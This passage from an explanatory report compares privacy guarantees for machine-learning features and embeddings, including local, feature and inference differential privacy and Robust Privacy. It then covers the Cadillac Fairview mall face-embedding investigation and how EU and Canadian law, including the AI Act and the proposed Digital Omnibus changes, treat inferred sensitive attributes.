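| 10 | 12.5% | 24.2% | 36.2% | 58.4% | Over 99.9% |

Reshaping the noise greatly improved accuracy at the larger values of ε, where an attacker could be almost certain of a private attribute without breaking the guarantee. A real attacker might do much worse than the guarantee allows, but that would have to be tested, just as it would for a defence with no guarantee. At ε = 1, where the guarantee is meaningful for such an attribute, accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing.

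Most of this loss of accuracy comes from sending the features instead of the predicted class. The classifier is public, so the device could run it and randomise the prediction. With ε = 5 and ten classes, the device could report its prediction unchanged 94% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other nine classes at random. Accuracy would be about 79%, compared with 37.5% for the best method in the table. Sending noised features makes sense only if the device cannot run the classifier or the recipient needs the features for something else.

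Reshaping helped more in a second test, which predicted a household's average electricity use from the previous 16 days. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, reshaping reduced the typical error from 8.82 to 0.54 kilowatt-hours per half hour. Without noise, the error was 0.07. A competing method, which uses private data in training, had an error of about 0.19 at the same ε.

### Narrower guarantees

Other researchers reduce the cost by promising less. Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes*, protect only chosen features of the training data. Two further proposals protect an input only from confusion with similar inputs: Tian and Tandon (2024), in *Inference Privacy*, use random noise, and Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, use predictions that stay the same when the input changes slightly. These guarantees differ in whom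 they protect and from whom:

| Guarantee | Who is protected | What the attacker sees | What the attacker cannot reliably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local differential privacy, including Ha and colleagues' method | The person whose features are sent | The noised features and anything computed from them | Distinguish the person's features from any others |
| Feature differential privacy | People in the training data | The trained model | Infer their private features beyond what their public features suggest |
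| Inference privacy | The person whose input the model processes | The noised output, or the noised input and anything computed from it | Distinguish the input from others within a set distance |
| Robust Privacy | The person whose input the model processes | Only the final label | Distinguish the input from others within a certified distance |

### Protecting chosen features of training data

Mahloujifar and colleagues call their guarantee feature differential privacy. Like ordinary differential privacy, it limits how much changing any one record can affect the trained model, but it covers only changes that leave the record's public features the same. If a company trains a model on photographs of cars and treats only the number plates as private, replacing the plate in one photograph with another must barely affect the model. The guarantee does not limit what the model learns about the rest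 of the car.

An attacker's chance of recovering a private feature from the model is at most

e^ε · b + δ,

where b is the best chance of guessing it from the public features alone, and δ is a small constant. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a number plate. With ε = 8, training on that photograph can raise this chance to no more than about 0.3%, plus δ. For a private attribute that is already an even guess, the formula gives a limit above 100%, which means no protection. The guarantee suits details that are hard to guess better than attributes such as sex.

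The method adds less noise during training because it splits the model's loss into two parts. One part depends only on public features and needs no noise, while the other covers what the private features add. In a test on purchase records with 600 features, the researchers treated 100 features and the task label as public. Accuracy was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than with ordinary differential privacy, and reached 46.8% at ε = 8.

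Public features can still identify someone. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of the Batmobile, whose owner anyone could name without seeing the license plate. The guarantee also doesn't stop an attacker from finding out that a record was in the training data, and it doesn't protect people whose data later passes through the finished model.

### Protecting inputs from close comparisons

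Tian and Tandon's inference privacy uses the same formula as local differential privacy, but only for pairs of inputs that are at most a distance r apart. If r is infinite, the two guarantees are the same. A device can achieve inference privacy by adding Gaussian noise to the input, with a standard deviation proportional to r/ε. The guarantee also covers features computed from the noised input, so it is relevant to split inference.

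How well the guarantee protects a private attribute depends on how far apart different people's data are. If a photograph of a man and the most similar photograph of a woman are ten times r apart, the guarantee for that pair weakens from ε to 10ε. With ε = 1, a given output could then be up to about 22,000 times as likely to come from one photograph as from the other, instead of at most 2.7 times.

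Accuracy falls quickly as the distance r grows. Tian and Tandon tested input noise on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network tuned to handle noise. With ε = 1, making r ten times larger lowered accuracy from 93.13% to 67.32%. Making ε ten times smaller instead had the same effect, since the noise depends only on the ratio of the two. Doing both lowered accuracy to 12.77%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

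Robust Privacy, introduced in January 2026, adapts a method for making classifiers resistant to small changes in the input. The service makes thousands of copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and reports the most common class. From the counts, it can calculate a distance R within which every other input would get the same answer, with a stated confidence such as 99%. Someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which of these inputs the person submitted. At 99% confidence, an attacker choosing between two of them would be right at most 50.5% of the time.

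Jin and colleagues tested this on 100,000 medical insurance records. A classifier predicted whether a patient was at high risk, and the attacker knew everything about the patient except their age. The researchers measured the range of ages, up to 60, that fitted a high-risk result. Without protection, the median range was 23.5 years. With the heaviest noise, it was about 30 years, and accuracy fell from 100% to 84.21%. With a lighter setting, it was 27.7 years, and accuracy was 92.86%.

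A certified distance alone does not show that the defence improves privacy, because an ordinary classifier also gives the same answer to many similar inputs. At the lowest noise setting, the median certified distance was about five years, but the range of possible ages was no wider than without protection.

The server still receives the original input, and the guarantee does not hold against anyone who can see the features. It would protect a patient from a colleague who saw the result on a screen, but not from the hospital partner or server operator who holds the embedding.

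## What has happened in deployed systems, and how does the law treat inferred attributes?

A Canadian mall company kept about five million face embeddings but said it stored only anonymous estimates of age and gender. In 2020, privacy commissioners ruled that the embeddings were sensitive personal information, although they found no evidence that the company or its supplier had used them to identify shoppers. In the EU, data can count as sensitive because of what they reveal indirectly, but only if they relate to an identifiable person. EU lawmakers are now negotiating how to apply the "identifiable person" condition when data pass to someone else.

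### The mall directories

Cadillac Fairview is one of the largest mall owners in North America. In July 2018, someone posted a photograph of a directory screen in its Calgary mall that displayed the terms "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2020) describes what the federal, Alberta and British Columbia privacy commissioners then found.

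The directories were touch-screen maps with cameras behind the glass. For two months in 2018, those in 12 malls captured an image of each face they detected and held it for a few milliseconds while software estimated the person's gender and which of eight age bands they belonged to. FaceNet, a face-recognition program, also converted the image into an embedding, which helped the software tell apart the people in front of the screen.

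The software then overwrote the image, but it sent the embedding to servers run by Mappedin, the company that supplied the directories. It also sent the age and gender estimates, the time, the location and a random tracking number.

Cadillac Fairview told the commissioners that it kept only the age and gender estimates. It also submitted a report by a professor who concluded that the estimates were anonymous, but he had worked from part of the program code and some correspondence, without the database. The commissioners obtained the database from a decommissioned server and found 5,061,324 embeddings in it. Mappedin could not explain why it had collected them, because the programmer responsible had left.

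Warburton (2020) reported for Reuters that the company had collected information on five million people. The actual number is unknown because the software made a new record each time it detected a face.

The random tracking numbers gave shoppers little protection. A shopper who walked away and came back got a new number, but a face-recognition program is designed to give similar embeddings to different pictures of the same face, so anyone with the database could have tried to link the visits. They could also have run FaceNet on a photograph of someone they knew and looked for the closest match, which might have shown when and where that person had shopped.

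Cadillac Fairview inferred two attributes by design, and its supplier stored features from which someone might have inferred others. Investigators found no attack on those features.

### Why the embeddings counted as sensitive

Canadian privacy law covers information about an identifiable individual. The commissioners reasoned that a face embedding comes from one particular person and can distinguish that person from others. They therefore considered it sensitive biometric information, whether or not anyone used it for identification. They treated capturing the image and computing the embedding as two separate collections of personal information.

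They accepted that an age and gender estimate would not be personal information by itself. It became personal information because Mappedin stored it with an embedding, a place and a time, which together created more than a "serious possibility" that someone could identify the shopper.

The commissioners reached the opposite conclusion about another system in the same malls, which tracked phones through their Wi-Fi signals. It used scrambled device identifiers and recorded only the rough zone each phone was in. The commissioners did not treat this information as personal because they saw no serious possibility that anyone could link it to the phone's owner. Coarsening and scrambling data can therefore exempt them from privacy law if the result cannot be traced to a person.

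The commissioners concluded that Cadillac Fairview should have asked shoppers for express consent. Its privacy policy mentioned cameras and predictions about visitors, but in the middle of a 5,000-word document. The company had switched the system off in July 2018, and it later deleted the embeddings it was not legally required to keep. It received no fine. It continued to deny that the system had collected personal information, and refused to promise that it would seek express consent if it used the technology again.

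### Facts that data reveal indirectly

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. In August 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled on whether they also cover attributes inferred from other data.

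The case, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), concerned a Lithuanian conflict-of-interest law that required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published these declarations online, and they could include the name of the person's partner. As the law firm Van Bael & Bellis explains, such a name is not inherently sensitive, but readers can deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. The Court therefore ruled that publishing it counted as processing special-category data.

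The GDPR refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The Court held that indirect clues count in both cases, even though "concerning" might suggest a more direct link. According to another law firm, Wiggin, the Court did not want to create a distinction between types of sensitive data that would be inconsistent with the rest of the GDPR.

By the same reasoning, embeddings that a fitness service stores to recommend workouts could be health data if they reveal which customers are pregnant. But the Court was considering a deduction that any reader could make with near certainty, so it did not have to decide how accurate an inference must be to count. An embedding reveals a pregnancy only to someone with a suitable classifier, and only as a probability. If every weak correlation counted, almost all data about people would be sensitive.

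The GDPR treats biometric data as special-category data only when they are processed to identify someone uniquely. An EU company that stored face embeddings just to count shoppers could argue that it had no such purpose. The Canadian commissioners gave no weight to that distinction under their own law. The EU company might still be processing special-category data if the embeddings revealed shoppers' ethnic origin.

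California's Senate Bill 1223 (2024) added neural data to the categories of sensitive data in the state's consumer privacy law. The bill defines neural data by its source, as information generated by measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. The brain-wave features in the NeuroPriv study would probably qualify, regardless of what they reveal. The definition excludes information inferred from non-neural data, so a guess about mental effort based on typing speed would not count, even if it were as accurate as one based on brain waves.

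### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act prohibits some inferences outright. Under Article 5(1)(g), which has applied since February 2025, nobody may sell, deploy or use an AI system that categorises individual people from their biometric data to infer any of the following:

- their sexual orientation or sex life
- their race
- their religion or philosophical outlook
- their politics
- whether they belong to a trade union

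Health, age and sex are not on the list. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban give an advertising display that responds to the viewer's age or gender as an ordinary example of biometric categorisation.

The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data sets, so a researcher who labels photographs by race to measure leakage could probably rely on that exception. Biometric categorisation for law enforcement is also exempt. The ban also excludes features that are technically inseparable from another service, such as a filter that lets online shoppers preview a product on their faces.

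A separate rule bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Commission's guidelines, this rule does not cover "intelligent billboards" aimed at customers. The Act still classifies such systems as high-risk, and other laws may restrict them.

The table applies these rules to a shop's kiosk. Its entries on stored embeddings follow from the wording of the ban, not from examples in the guidelines.

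| Practice | Banned by these two rules? |
|---|---|
| Estimating shoppers' age and gender | No |
| Estimating shoppers' emotions | No, but high-risk |
| Tracking employees' emotions | Yes, unless for medical or safety reasons |
| Estimating each shopper's race from their face | Yes |
| Storing face embeddings that happen to reveal race | No |
| Using a classifier to infer individuals' race from those embeddings | Yes |

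The AI Act therefore prohibits one kind of attack but does not require anyone to prevent the leakage that makes it possible. Violations can lead to fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur points out that the guidelines are not binding.

### The proposed changes to EU data law

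The GDPR applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing this definition in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, data would not be personal for an organisation that had no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, even if another organisation could identify them.

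The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change in a joint opinion of February 2026, summarised by LexisNexis. They warned that it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data and go further than the Court of Justice had. Noerr, a law firm, considers the Commission's approach right in principle.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026. It left the definition unchanged, but added an article on pseudonymised data, which cannot be attributed to a person without additional information kept separately. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes how it would work:

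- Pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that could not identify the people concerned.
- If that third party passed the data to someone who could identify them, the GDPR would apply again.
- Anyone processing data on another organisation's behalf would always remain subject to the GDPR.

If a hospital shares embeddings of brain scans without patients' names, a start-up that receives them and has no other information about the patients might not be handling personal data, even if it could predict their sex from the embeddings. Another hospital that held earlier scans of the same people could, with suitable encoders, match most of the embeddings to its own patients, so the embeddings would probably be personal data there. In split inference, a cloud provider that runs the server for an app company would still be covered by data protection law, because it acts on the company's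 behalf.

The Council also supports an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets or models by accident. Companies would have to delete any such data they found or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. An earlier draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), excluded sensitive data collected through users' prompts from the exception, which would include health information that people typed into a company's chatbot.

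Another proposed exception would allow biometric verification, which compares a person with one stored record to confirm who they are. The data protection authorities welcome this exception where the means of verification are under the person's sole control. The exception would not cover searching a database to identify someone, as an attacker might do with the mall embeddings.

The Council's position has critics on both sides. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that member states were following the regulators' advice to delete part of the Commission's proposal. After the October agreement, the privacy group noyb accused member states of approving the "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies. In November, a statement from a coalition of civil society groups, unions, academics and companies, published by the French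 human rights organisation LDH, warned that the package would weaken fundamental rights and make the law more complicated.

None of these changes to data protection law is in force. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that the European Parliament expects to agree on its own in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that.

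### Whether perturbation changes the legal status

An embedding is personal data only if it relates to an identifiable person, even when someone can infer an attribute from it. If it does relate to such a person, the 2022 ruling may make it special-category data when it reveals an attribute such as an illness. A defender who wants to change the legal status of features therefore has to consider identification separately from attribute inference.

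Most of the defences tested so far would probably not make features anonymous. In the NeuroPriv study, for example, an attacker choosing from a closed list of people still picked the right person about half the time after the heaviest masking. A lower success rate might be enough, but neither Canada's "serious possibility" test nor the EU's test of means "reasonably likely" to be used sets a numerical threshold. The Council wants the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, to explain which techniques make data anonymous or effectively pseudonymous.

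Erasing one attribute does not make an embedding anonymous, since the rest of it may still identify the person. Erasure might take the embedding out of the special categories of personal data, but only if realistic attackers cannot recover the attribute. LEACE would be a weak basis for claiming this, because it does not stop small neural networks from recovering the attribute.

Conversely, a defence might hide identity in an embedding so well that the GDPR no longer applies to the recipient, while leaving an illness easy to predict. If the recipient later learned from another source whose embedding it was, the illness would be exposed too.

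Perturbation also does not avoid the rules on collecting the original data, because it happens after collection. A kiosk that added noise to an embedding before sending it would still have captured an image of a face, and the Canadian commissioners considered that a collection of personal information even when the image lasted only milliseconds.

Protecting data that remain personal can still help a company comply with the law. The Council's May draft lists pseudonymisation as a possible security measure. Under the draft, privacy-preserving techniques and measures against data leakage should also count when a company weighs its interest in developing AI against people's rights.

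A company that used PASS with photographs of recognisable faces would still release personal data, but about the people in the pool instead of its own users.
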